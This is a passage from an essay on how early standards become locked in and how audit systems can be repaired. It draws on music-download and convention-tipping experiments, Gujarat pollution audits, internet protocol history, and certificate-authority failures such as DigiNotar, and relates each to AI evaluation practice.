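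About a fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this larger group among eight separate "worlds", each with its own counts starting at zero. The same songs therefore had eight histories with similar audiences.

The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among visitors who saw no counts. Better songs did better on average. The best ones never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated in a few hits than they were among visitors who chose independently. A song's share also differed more from world to world than chance alone would explain.

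The team then ran a second experiment in which visitors who could see the counts also saw the songs listed in order of popularity, and both effects became stronger. The ordering may not account for all of the increase, because the researchers did not randomly assign visitors to the two experiments. Women made up 36% of participants in the first and 74% in the second.

On average, visitors listened to fewer than four of the 48 songs. The counts probably had their effect largely by influencing which songs visitors listened to at all. Someone who skims a long list of benchmarks and tries the ones with the most users is choosing in much the same way.

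A song doesn't become more useful when strangers download it, so early luck can evidently matter without a network effect. But participants weren't locked into a song, and all 48 songs started together, so the experiment can't show whether a better song introduced later would have caught up. Quality limited how much luck could affect a song's success, which is encouraging for AI evaluation, although errors in a benchmark may take months to find, while a listener can recognise a bad song within seconds.

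### How many people it takes to change a convention

An accidental choice matters less if a few determined people can overturn it later. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and formed ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired members at random, showed both partners the same face, and had each type in a name for it. Both partners earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon agreed on one name.

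The researchers then added people working for them who kept pushing a new name. In five groups, these committed members made up at most 21% of the total, and on average 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, they made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other members adopted the new name in every group. In one pair of groups, a single extra committed member made the difference between the new name failing and catching on.

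The researchers' model can explain such a sharp threshold, even though a quarter of the group is still a clear minority. In the model, people choose the name that has been most common among their recent partners, and the data suggested that participants looked back over roughly 12 rounds. Suppose that all ordinary members still use the old name. If 21% of the group is committed to the new one, a member has about a 0.5% chance of having met it in at least 7 of the last 12 rounds. At 25%, the chance is about 1.4%, nearly three times as high. The few members who convert make the new name a little more common, which makes further conversions more likely.

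Centola and colleagues don't expect the 25% threshold to hold everywhere. In their model, longer memories raise the threshold, though it stays well below half. A bias towards the old convention raises the threshold only slightly, but they did not test this with people, and the conventions in the experiment were very new.

A group of AI laboratories would differ from the groups in the experiment in other ways too. The committed members in the experiment did not need to earn anything from matching, whereas a laboratory that reported only on an unpopular benchmark would be at a disadvantage because its results would be hard to compare. One large developer may also influence the other laboratories more than ten small ones would. The new name in the experiment was no better than the old one, so a committed quarter could presumably replace a good practice as easily as a bad one.

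### Paying pollution auditors in Gujarat

Users who agree on a good test still need someone to apply it honestly. The best experimental evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required outside audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and reported in a fixed format. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could remove an auditor who filed false reports.

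But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial described below, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the system produced unreliable information.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system and made four changes for the other 233, which they had chosen at random:

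- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

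Near the end of the trial, the engineers also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The gap was especially large for airborne particles, where auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit and the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% in the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

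The four changes together reduced false passes by about 80% but did not eliminate them. Auditors still put 39% of plants in the band just below the particle limit, where the engineers found 14%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Comparing each firm with itself over the two years, the researchers found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

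About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system contributed to this gap, which shrinks to 0.11 when the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

The regulator's habits probably explain why the dirtiest plants improved most. It rarely sent closure warnings to plants just over the limit or cut off their electricity, but it took one of these steps in over 70% of cases where a plant was at more than ten times the limit. More honest audits gave a plant a reason to clean up only if a bad report was likely to have consequences.

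The plants received all four changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Some evidence suggests that the bonus helped. The pollution that auditors reported at these plants fell through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. However, the bonus started everywhere at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Weaker evidence suggests that the repeat measurements also helped, since auditors whose clients had recently received a repeat visit reported more accurately at plants under the old system.

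Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the package depends on the others. Without checks, an auditor can keep a higher fee or share it with the plant. Checks do little while plants choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still wins business. A randomly assigned auditor who earns less than the cost of the measurements still has a reason to skip them. The researchers tentatively estimate that the package costs about $1,300 per plant and yields about $7,300 in benefits, though these figures rest on strong assumptions.

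The trial supports part of the worry about early choices. A payment rule dating from 1996 was still producing false reports 13 years later, even though everyone involved knew it. But the practice was not hard to change once the regulator was willing to act, and many of the same auditors began reporting more honestly within the first year. Openness had little to do with the improvement, since the reports already had a standard format and none of the four changes made them public or let new kinds of firm become auditors. The trial is relevant to AI because AI developers usually choose their own auditors.

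### Stakes, time and things that are hard to measure

The stakes in these experiments were small. Students in Heggedal and Helland's experiment earned an average of 196 Norwegian kroner for about 75 minutes, and the music listeners risked only some boredom. People may experiment more freely when mistakes have such minor consequences, which would make a bad standard look easier to escape than it is.

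The laboratory games also leave out accumulated code, staff training and laws that name a particular standard. None of these experiments tested the effect of a switching cost, but even a modest one could change the result of the platform game. Moving from B to A gains each player 2 points a period, or 20 points over the ten periods in which both platforms are open. Suppose that each player also loses 15 points by moving. Each of the four would still gain 5 points if they all moved together at the first opportunity. But a player who moved alone would lose 6 points in the first period on top of the 15, so waiting for somebody else to move would be much more attractive.

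The Gujarat experiment involved real factories and penalties and ran for longer, but two years is still a short time to test an audit system. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

Pollution is also easier to recheck than most of what an AI auditor examines. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same gas. Another evaluator can likewise rerun an AI benchmark test if the developer keeps the same version of the model available. But two careful and honest auditors may disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. If a bonus depended on matching a second auditor's opinion, the first auditor would have a reason to guess what the second would say.

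## Internet protocols: what an open process secured and what it did not

The trial in Gujarat lasted two years, but the internet's protocols, the rules computers follow when they exchange data, have been in use for more than forty. That is long enough to see which early choices survived and what it took to change them. Many of these protocols come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which is about as open as a standards body can be. If openness keeps poor practice from becoming established, the IETF's record should show it.

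### How the IETF writes a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) started in 1986, when the internet was still a research network. It publishes its standards in numbered documents called Requests for Comments (RFCs), which anyone can read for free. Its process is also open. Anyone can join a mailing list and propose or object to a protocol without applying for membership, and the archives are public.

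*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010) describes how a proposal becomes an IETF standard. People who have noticed a problem ask a steering group of about twenty mostly long-standing participants for permission to form a working group. Anyone can then post a proposal, called an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless its authors revise it. The working group argues about the draft by email and at three meetings a year, looking for "rough consensus", which has no formal definition but means the support of well over 51% of active participants. Once the working group's chair decides there is rough consensus, the steering group reviews the draft and asks the whole IETF for comments before publishing it as an RFC.

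A new IETF specification starts as a Proposed Standard and can't reach the top grade until at least two independent implementations work with each other. This rule catches ambiguities that readers miss. If two teams work only from the text and their programs can't communicate, the text probably needs fixing. Two teams could do the same for an AI benchmark by writing separate harnesses from its written description and comparing the scores. This would probably have exposed the differences in wording and temperature that Epoch AI found between versions of GPQA-Diamond.

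The check comes late, though, because a Proposed Standard doesn't need working code, and many protocols in everyday use never advance beyond that stage. In the IETF mailing list discussion *Re: "why I quit writing internet standards"*, Clausen (2014) wanted running code to be compulsory for every standard, after a trial period of perhaps a year.

### OSI was open too

The internet runs on a pair of protocols called TCP/IP. IP gives packets of data an address and forwards them across networks, and TCP checks that they all arrive in the right order. In the 1980s TCP/IP had a serious rival in Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of standards from the international body ISO. The historian Andrew Russell writes in *The Internet That Wasn't* (*IEEE Spectrum*, 2013) that OSI's worldwide adoption looked inevitable by the middle of the decade.

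OSI began in 1977, when representatives of the British computer industry asked ISO for standards that would let different makers' computers work together. They wanted to compete with IBM and the telephone monopolies. Delegates from ten countries came to the first full meeting in 1978, and all of them had market interests to protect. The computer engineers wanted each packet to travel separately, while the telephone engineers wanted to set up a connection first, as in a phone call. They never settled the argument, so OSI included both designs and became larger and more complicated. Delegates even quarrelled over whether a standard should read "you will comply" or "you should comply".

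ISO published the overall model in 1984, and individual standards followed. Governments were enthusiastic. In 1985 the US Defense Department accepted advice to move from TCP/IP to OSI, and in 1988 the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy only OSI-compliant computers after August 1990. But the work was slow and the products were late. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, a supporter of OSI, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. The project petered out in the mid-1990s.

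Russell blames OSI's commitment to openness. Its rules gave every interested party the right to take part, including companies that did not want it to succeed quickly. One American delegate recalled that IBM's representatives skilfully exploited disputes among the other participants.

The development of TCP/IP was less open when its designers made the main decisions. Vint Cerf had chaired an international group that agreed on a protocol in 1975, but the telephone industry's standards body rejected it as risky and untested. Cerf resigned and went to work with Robert Kahn at ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, where they developed the internet's protocols within a small community of contractors. ARPA and another defence agency paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems. On 1 January 1983, ARPA stopped supporting the old protocol on its network, so contractors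 had to switch to stay connected.

OSI's process was open, but ISO charged for copies of its standards. TCP/IP had free specifications and working code, but a small group made the early decisions. The contest is therefore evidence for open specifications and, if anything, against giving every interested party a say at the start. It also shows how much government mandates can differ. ARPA controlled a network that people already used, and it had paid for the software they needed, whereas the Commerce Department could only tell agencies what to buy.

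One contest isn't enough to separate these causes, and TCP/IP had other advantages. In *OSI*, a post to an internet history mailing list, Chiappa (2013) considered Russell's account largely accurate but thought it focused too much on the standards process. Chiappa thought network effects made TCP/IP's head start very important. Public money helped pay for that head start.

In 1992 several internet leaders recommended that the community consider OSI technology to fix routing problems and an expected shortage of addresses. Hundreds of engineers protested at a meeting and then removed the leaders. Russell attributes this to prejudice against OSI. *OSI*, a post by Crocker (2013) in the same discussion, calls that a gross mischaracterisation. Crocker sat on the IETF's steering group at the time and thought the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance. By Crocker's account, the members rebelled because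 their leaders had chosen it before the community finished comparing the options. An open process can evidently stop a hasty decision, but the address shortage continued for decades after this dispute.

### The web and Gopher in 1993

The closest thing to a natural experiment on openness is the contest between the web and Gopher, a system from the University of Minnesota that let people find documents on the internet through menus. Its developers released it in April 1991, and for the next two years it was much more popular than the web, which Tim Berners-Lee had invented at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Minnesota then decided to charge commercial users hundreds or thousands of dollars (MinnPost, *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol*, 2016), whereas CERN gave up all its rights to the basic web software on 30 April 1993.

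Minnesota's fee applied more narrowly than many people feared. In *gopher licensing* (Johnson, 1993), an online discussion that began that February, a network manager at the University of Oregon asked whether Minnesota claimed to own the protocol itself. Gopher's developers replied that they wanted money only for commercial use of their own programs. Anyone could write a separate Gopher program and do what they liked with it, so the specification was still open. But users worried that the university's lawyers would be stricter than its programmers, and a contributor at a NASA centre wanted to see a legal document before putting much more time into Gopher. Uncertainty about the terms may have harmed Gopher as much as the fee did.

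The timing makes it hard to isolate the effect of the fee. Most of these dates and traffic figures come from Lee, in *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?*:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1993 | The web carries 0.002% of traffic on the internet's backbone and ranks 127th among its sources |
| Early 1993 | Mosaic, the first popular web browser, comes out |
| February 1993 | Gopher users begin arguing online about fees |
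| April 1993 | CERN gives up its rights to the web software |
| June 1993 | The web carries 0.25% of traffic and ranks 21st |
| September 1993 | Gopher ranks 10th and the web 16th |
| Spring 1994 | The web overtakes Gopher |

The web's share grew 125-fold between January and June, but the fee, Mosaic and CERN's decision all date from the same months. Lee also warns that the figures exaggerate the web's lead, because opening a web page usually transfers many more files than opening a Gopher document.

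CERN may have been generous partly because it had watched Minnesota's users revolt. It had considered charging too. A memo by Berners-Lee on distributing the web software contains a price list for browsers. Cailliau, who worked with him on the web, recalls several pricing proposals and says that what had happened with Gopher was not encouraging.

The evidence that Gopher's licence fee mattered is mostly testimony. Lee quotes Berners-Lee as saying that rumours of licensing led people to reconsider Gopher. Meshed Insights' *WWW* (2013) is a first-hand account by someone who worked at IBM at the time and chose the web partly because a Gopher server might need a licence, but also because Gopher was more complicated.

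Gopher traffic still grew elevenfold during 1993, and by April 1994 there were 6,958 known Gopher servers. The web had only a little over 500 servers in late 1993, according to CERN. The web's advantage was among new users, and Mosaic gave them good reasons to choose it. Mosaic was easy to use and could show pictures within the text, and the wait for those pictures became more bearable when modem speeds doubled in 1994. Mosaic was also a commercial product, so charging businesses was evidently not enough to make a product fail. Gopher's team never had more than six core members, who also had to answer the university's computer help line.

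Mosaic could also open Gopher documents, another advantage that simple models of lock-in leave out. This made it a one-way converter. Suppose there were 1,000 Gopher servers and 50 web servers. An ordinary Gopher program could reach only the 1,000 Gopher servers, while Mosaic could reach all 1,050. Readers therefore lost nothing by switching, however large Gopher's lead was. Publishers had the opposite incentive, because a Gopher document reached users of both programs. This may help explain why new Gopher servers kept appearing after readers had started to leave.

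The fee probably sped up Gopher's decline by driving away outside programmers, but a free Gopher without pictures seems unlikely to have beaten Mosaic. The case is modest evidence for open specifications and licences, and stronger evidence that a popular early standard can quickly lose its users to a newcomer that can read everything published under the old one.

### Success doesn't require security

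In 2008 Dave Thaler and Bernard Aboba reviewed a range of cases, including this one, in RFC 5218, *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* They concluded that what matters most at the start is that a protocol meets a real need and that people can adopt it gradually, without waiting for everyone else. When rival protocols do equally well on both, freely available code and specifications can decide which one succeeds.

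Technical quality was usually not a main reason for early success, and Thaler and Aboba thought that many successful protocols would fail the IETF's review today. Gopher's developers similarly told MinnPost that an Austrian system called Hyper-G was better than either Gopher or the web but was never widely adopted.

Thaler and Aboba also found that security and an open process for maintaining the specification made little difference at first. They picked their cases with hindsight, so this is informed judgement more than measurement. But it suggests how an open system can acquire serious flaws. A protocol can spread without security, and by the time its users need security, the protocol is too widely used to change easily.

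Under the internet's 1982 email standard, the sending computer states who a message is from and the receiving computer has no way to check. Engineers later added two kinds of proof: a public list of the computers allowed to send mail for an organisation, and a digital signature on each message. Neither spread quickly. A mail provider that rejected all messages that lacked this proof would have lost a lot of genuine mail, but as long as providers accepted those messages, senders had little reason to add it.

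Google and Yahoo broke the deadlock in February 2024, when they began requiring organisations that send mail in bulk to prove where it came from. The technical standards for doing this had been available for years, and anyone could use them for free. Google and Yahoo could pressure senders to comply because a company whose messages don't reach Gmail users can't reach many of its customers.

Routing has the same weakness. Since 1989, networks have used the Border Gateway Protocol to tell their neighbours which addresses they can deliver data to, and the neighbours pass the message on. The original design included no check that these announcements were true. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route, which spread to networks abroad and cut off the site for much of the world for about two hours.

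The two main repairs to routing have been adopted at very different rates. One lets the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed record of which network may announce it. Any network can check these records without waiting for others, and by 2024 they covered about half of the routes on the internet. The other, which the IETF published in 2017, verifies every step of a route. It gives full protection only if all the networks along the route take part, and hardly any use it. Thaler and Aboba's point about gradual adoption applies to repairs as well as to new protocols.

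### Thirty years of moving to IPv6

The address shortage behind the 1992 revolt came from an early decision to use 32-bit addresses in version 4 of IP (IPv4), which allows only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, addresses. This was plenty for a research experiment but is far too few now. In December 1995, the IETF published a successor, IPv6, with 128-bit addresses, which provide enough for any foreseeable use.

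According to Russell, IPv6 carried about 1% of internet traffic in 2013, 18 years into the transition from IPv4. About half of Google's users now reach it over IPv6, though this figure measures users rather than traffic. The transition has taken more than thirty years, even though the specification is free and nobody doubts that IPv4 is short of addresses.

A computer that has only an IPv6 address can't talk directly to one that has only an IPv4 address. Early adopters therefore had to run both protocols and still needed IPv4 addresses. Suppose that 99% of websites support IPv6 and each customer uses 50 sites, chosen independently. The chance that all 50 support IPv6 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so an internet provider that dropped IPv4 would cut off nearly four in ten customers from at least one site they use. Most of the savings from moving to IPv6 come only when the provider can turn IPv4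 off.

Address sharing also made it easier to put off replacing IPv4, because it relieved the address shortage just enough to keep the protocol in use. Home routers let a whole household share one IPv4 address, and some providers now put many households behind a single address. This workaround is clumsy and makes some services harder to run, but each provider can adopt it alone.

The networks that moved to IPv6 fastest tended to be those for which the shortage of IPv4 addresses was most expensive. T-Mobile in the United States gives many phones only an IPv6 address and translates their traffic when they contact a site that supports only IPv4. This true converter made it worthwhile to move early. Such a converter can shorten lock-in because it lets people leave the old system without losing contact with those still on it, whereas a fix that makes the old system more tolerable can prolong lock-in.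 In AI evaluation, a tool that reads old logs into a new format might be a converter of this kind, while a script that patches the known errors in an old benchmark might be a fix that prolongs lock-in.

The choice of 32-bit addresses was reasonable but went out of date. Liebowitz and Margolis might put it in their second degree of path dependence, in which a choice turns out badly but nobody could have known it would. An open process allowed the IETF to agree on a replacement within a few years, but the IETF cannot make anyone install it. ARPA could set a switchover date in 1983 because it controlled a small network, but by 1995 nobody controlled the internet.

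### Extension points that stop working

Protocol designers can't foresee everything, so they leave room for later additions. A message may include a field with spare values, and programs must ignore any value they don't recognise. These extension points are supposed to prevent lock-in, but they often fail if nobody uses them.

Suppose a programmer misreads the rule and writes a server that drops the connection when it sees an unfamiliar value. If nobody sends such a value for ten years, the mistake causes no trouble and the server may spread to thousands of sites. When somebody then tries to use the extension point, connections fail, and users blame the new feature because everything worked before. Engineers call it ossification when installed programs block changes that the specification still allows.

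This happened to TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The browser starts each connection by sending the number of the newest TLS version it supports, and the server is supposed to reply with the newest version both support. Many servers broke when they received a version number they didn't recognize. TLS 1.3, released in 2018, therefore had to leave the old version field permanently set to 1.2 and put the real version number elsewhere.

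One remedy is to send meaningless values on purpose. RFC 8701, which David Benjamin of Google wrote in 2020, permanently reserves a set of such values in TLS. Browsers include a random selection of them in ordinary connections. A correct server ignores them, while a faulty one fails immediately, usually during its maker's own testing. The scheme, called GREASE, is meant to keep TLS open to new extensions.

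A careless programmer could still make a server ignore the reserved values but reject all other unknown ones. In RFC 9170 (2021), Martin Thomson and Tommy Pauly therefore recommend frequent real use as the best protection, with dummy values as a substitute where real use is rare.

The method would be easy to apply to AI evaluation. A new result format will need extra fields for kinds of test that nobody has invented yet. Harnesses could add a few meaningless fields to their logs from the beginning, so that any analysis program that can't handle new fields breaks while there are only a few users. This would take little work, and nobody would have to predict what the future fields will contain.

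### The price of consensus

Simcoe measured how the IETF became slower to reach consensus as the internet became commercial. The study, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012, covers 2,601 drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003. On average, a standard took 774 days from first draft to final revision. Over roughly the same period, the private sector's share of participants rose from about 50% to more than 80%.

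Simcoe theorizes that companies with money at stake hold out for the technology that suits them. To test this, he calculated the share of email addresses on each working group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. But commercially important groups might also tackle harder problems, which would slow them down even without conflict. Simcoe therefore compared standards with RFCs that only give information or describe experiments. These RFCs go through the same review, often in the same groups, but carry no official endorsement, so companies have much less reason to fight over them.

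A higher commercial share lengthened the wait for standards relative to these other documents. The size of the effect depends on the method:

| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point | Extra days for a 30-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| All published documents | 7.8 | 234 |
| Similar documents from the same working group | 5.4 | 162 |
| Adjusted for drafts that may have changed type during review | 12.3 | 369 |

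The last estimate is imprecise, but all three are in the same direction. Simcoe's main figure is about eight months. The effect was larger for protocols close to applications, where companies were competing to introduce new products. It was smaller for the basic protocols that direct traffic, which the IETF had largely settled before the companies arrived.

Commercial conflict doesn't explain most of the slowdown, however. The time to finish a standard grew by 49 days a year, while the time to finish other documents, which commercial conflict supposedly didn't affect, grew by 31 days a year, more than 60% as much. The organisation's growth and the complexity of its work may account for much of this shared increase.

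The process is still slow. In a sample of RFCs from 2018, Huitema (2021), in RFC 8963, found that the average one took three years and four months, including two years and ten months in its working group. Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino (2018), in *Learning When to Quit*, estimated that 60% of IETF proposals were good enough to publish but that only a third of those survived the review process.

A technology may improve while people argue about it, so some of the delay may be useful. In earlier drafts of his study, Simcoe found that standards that took longer also attracted more citations, though people may just argue longer over important standards. He did not measure whether users gained or lost from the wait.

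Standards with an author from a university or a non-profit took about five months longer, relative to other documents, than those with only commercial authors. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to bargain with because they can't trade patent licences or give way on one standard in return for help with another. When he compared documents within the same working group, the gap fell to three months and could have been due to chance. If the gap is real, independent AI evaluators could face the same disadvantage in a committee full of developers, even with an equal right to speak.

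Simcoe thinks the internet succeeded partly because engineers settled many of its key protocols before there was much money in them. It is probably too late for AI evaluation to do the same, since large companies already sell the systems that the tests compare. But the internet's early years also produced mail and routing protocols that don't verify what a sender tells them. Their designers mostly knew and trusted one another, which helped them agree quickly but also meant they saw little need for authentication.

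## Certificate authorities: weak audits and later repair

Early email and routing had no way to verify who was sending what, but the web has had one since its first commercial years. When someone opens their bank's website, the browser checks whether the computer at the other end belongs to the bank, relying on companies called certificate authorities to vouch for websites. These companies worked under weak rules for more than fifteen years before practice improved, so their history is a good test of whether late repair is possible.

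### How a browser recognises a website

A website's owner first creates two mathematically linked keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. With the private key, the owner can produce a digital signature that anyone can check with the public key but nobody else can forge.

An attacker can also create two keys and claim that they belong to the bank. Certificates are meant to prevent this. A certificate is a small file that links a site's name to its public key. An authority signs the file with its own private key, after checking that the applicant controls the site. When a browser connects, four things happen:

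1. The site sends its certificate and proves that it has the matching private key by signing some fresh data.
2. The browser checks that the certificate covers the site's name and hasn't expired.
3. The browser checks the authority's signature. The signer often has a certificate from a higher authority, so the browser follows the chain upwards.
4. The browser checks that the chain ends at an authority on a list that came with the browser or the operating system. This list is the root store.

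If a check fails, the browser shows a warning.

Any authority on a browser's list can sign a certificate for any website, so an attacker who breaks into the most careless authority can impersonate a bank that uses the most careful one. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis of a 2011 break-in by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, put the number of authorities on a browser's list at about 600. If each had only a one in a thousand chance of a serious breach in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one breach that year would be 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%. ENISA also pointed out that users have no say in which authority a website uses, so websites have little incentive to choose a more secure one.

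### Netscape's list

In 1994 Netscape was preparing a browser that could encrypt credit card numbers, but no certificate authority served the general public. According to O'Reilly's *Certification Authority Certificates*, Netscape decided against setting up its own because other companies might have considered that anticompetitive. It turned to RSA Data Security, which had supplied its encryption software. RSA spun off its certificate business as VeriSign in April 1995.

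Netscape built its list of trusted authorities into the browser. In a December 1994 mailing list post, the Netscape engineer Kipp Hickman explained that the browser would automatically trust any server with a certificate from a listed authority. "Admittedly this is primitive, but it's a start," he wrote. The steps he described included checking the certificate's signature, issuer and dates, but not whether the name on it matched the site, which another subscriber had just asked about.

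*The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures* (Mueller, 2026) traces today's system to this built-in list, which made browser makers the real root authorities. Many people had expected governments to have that role. The telecommunications standard that defined the certificate format assumed that national authorities would sit at the top, and in 1995 Utah passed a law making a state agency the root authority. A national system might have limited the damage from one bad authority, but it was not ready when online shops needed certificates. It was also risky because the US government wanted access to people's private keys.

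The certificate format did not require the flaw. Since 1999, the internet version of the format has included an optional field that restricts an authority to certain names, but browser makers rarely insisted on it. An authority was also a better business if it could serve customers anywhere. VeriSign had sold over 485,000 website certificates by the end of 2000.

### Audits that the authorities bought

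Websites paid the certificate authorities, which paid their own auditors. According to the PKI Consortium (2013), the authorities' trade group, there were no criteria for auditing an authority in the 1990s, so the authorities hired accountants to carry out a type of audit called SAS 70. Ryan Sleevi of Google told the industry in a 2018 talk that SAS 70 was really about financial controls. According to his slides, *What's Wrong with the Ecosystem*, two replacements appeared in 2000, when American and Canadian accountants' institutes published criteria called WebTrust and the European standards body ETSI published its own.

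KPMG's *Digital Certificates, Authentication, and Trust on the Internet* (2002) explains that WebTrust auditors compared a certificate authority with some baseline criteria and with its own published practices. WebTrust didn't specify how thoroughly an authority had to identify its customers. Some newer authorities were selling cheap certificates without confirming which organisation was buying them, and browsers showed the same padlock for these as for any other certificate. Careful authorities therefore had higher costs and no visible advantage. KPMG, as an audit firm, had an interest in stricter checks, but its description of the padlock was correct.

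Browser makers were slow to require audits of certificate authorities. Microsoft began requiring annual WebTrust audits in 2001, but KPMG found that Netscape and AOL still had no formal requirement a year later. By 2013 all the major browser makers required a WebTrust or ETSI audit, and the PKI Consortium acknowledged that browser makers could force every authority to complete one. The auditor's report was public, but outsiders could not see which certificates an authority had signed. The authority also still chose and paid its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did.

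### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a small Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs how an intruder took control of it. The intruder entered its web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificates on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, when staff repaired a routine test that compared its certificates with its office records. It revoked the false certificates it could find and hired a security firm. By the end of July it thought it had contained the problem and had not warned its customers or the government.

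DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered Google's websites. In August, somebody used it to impersonate Google. Investigators counted 298,140 victims' internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, and estimated that the attack affected about 300,000 people. The attacker could most likely read their email. The attack became public on 28 August, after a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning that Google's Chrome browser had displayed. Chrome had an extra check for Google's own sites, which most other websites lacked.

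The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more. The intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers and tampered with the logs, which were on the same machines. Browser makers couldn't block certificates that nobody knew about, so they removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities. The Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust on 3 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

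DigiNotar had passed its audits. In November 2010, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that its system for issuing certificates met two ETSI standards. Yet ENISA lists missing antivirus protection, weak administrator passwords and insufficient logging among DigiNotar's failings. Frantzen (2011) reported in *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates* that the Dutch telecoms regulator found that DigiNotar had violated one of those standards on quite a few points. Some of these faults may have developed after the audit. In an earlier report on DigiNotar, signed by de Bruijn (2008), PricewaterhouseCoopers had also warned that errors or fraud could go undetected. Still, a clean audit evidently gave browser makers little information about whether an authority was secure.

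### Common rules and public logs

Authorities and browser makers had been meeting in a voluntary group, the CA/Browser Forum, since 2005. It adopted its Baseline Requirements in November 2011, two months after DigiNotar's bankruptcy, although it had begun drafting them before the break-in. Auditors now had a common set of rules to check, including minimum key sizes, a maximum certificate lifetime, and a requirement to revoke certificates within 24 hours in some circumstances. The first version still allowed an authority to use "any other method" it considered good enough to confirm that an applicant controlled a site, and the Forum did not remove this option until 2017. The Forum has no power to punish authorities, but they follow its rules because browser makers can stop trusting their certificates if they don't.

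Google introduced a different kind of repair, Certificate Transparency, in 2013. Before an authority issues a certificate, it sends the contents to public logs. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp and promises to add the entry, typically within a day. The authority then issues the certificate with timestamps from at least two logs. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack these timestamps.

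The logs depend on hash functions, which turn any file into a short fingerprint. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. Suppose a log contains four certificates, A, B, C and D. The log's software calculates a fingerprint for each, then combines A's and B's into a fingerprint for the pair AB and does the same for CD. It combines those two into a single top fingerprint, which the operator signs and publishes.

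Someone who wants to confirm that C is in the log needs only two other fingerprints, those of D and AB, which together are called an inclusion proof. They calculate C's fingerprint, combine it with D's to get CD's, combine that with AB's, and compare the result with the published top fingerprint. Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so a log of a billion certificates needs about 30, which take up less than a kilobyte.

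A related calculation shows whether the operator has rewritten old entries. When the operator adds certificates E and F to the log, the new top fingerprint combines the old one with the fingerprint of EF. Anyone who saved the old top fingerprint can ask for EF's and recalculate the new one. If the operator has deleted C, the result won't match the new top fingerprint the operator published. The operator therefore can't remove or change entries without risking detection.

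An operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, which is one reason to require more than one log and have observers compare what they see. Somebody also has to check the logs for false certificates. A website's owner can do this with a program that reports any certificate for the site that the owner didn't order. DigiNotar's false Google certificate went unnoticed outside the company for 49 days. Under today's rules, Chrome would reject it unless it came with log timestamps, in which case Google could probably find it within a day or so.

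Public logs also reveal site names that owners may have wanted to keep private, such as those of unreleased products or internal systems. This is a milder version of the problem with publishing test questions for AI models, because a certificate still works after everyone has seen it.

### Removing larger authorities

Browser makers removed DigiNotar within days, but removing a large authority would affect far more websites. Comodo, which had roughly a quarter of the market, suffered a similar attack in March 2011 and stayed on the lists. ENISA suggested that authorities of this size might be too large to fail. If a quarter of secure websites displayed warnings, many visitors would ignore them. When a New Zealand bank accidentally let its certificate expire, all but one of 300 users dismissed the warning. Comodo also differed from DigiNotar in its response, revoking its nine false certificates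 within hours and promptly telling the browser makers.

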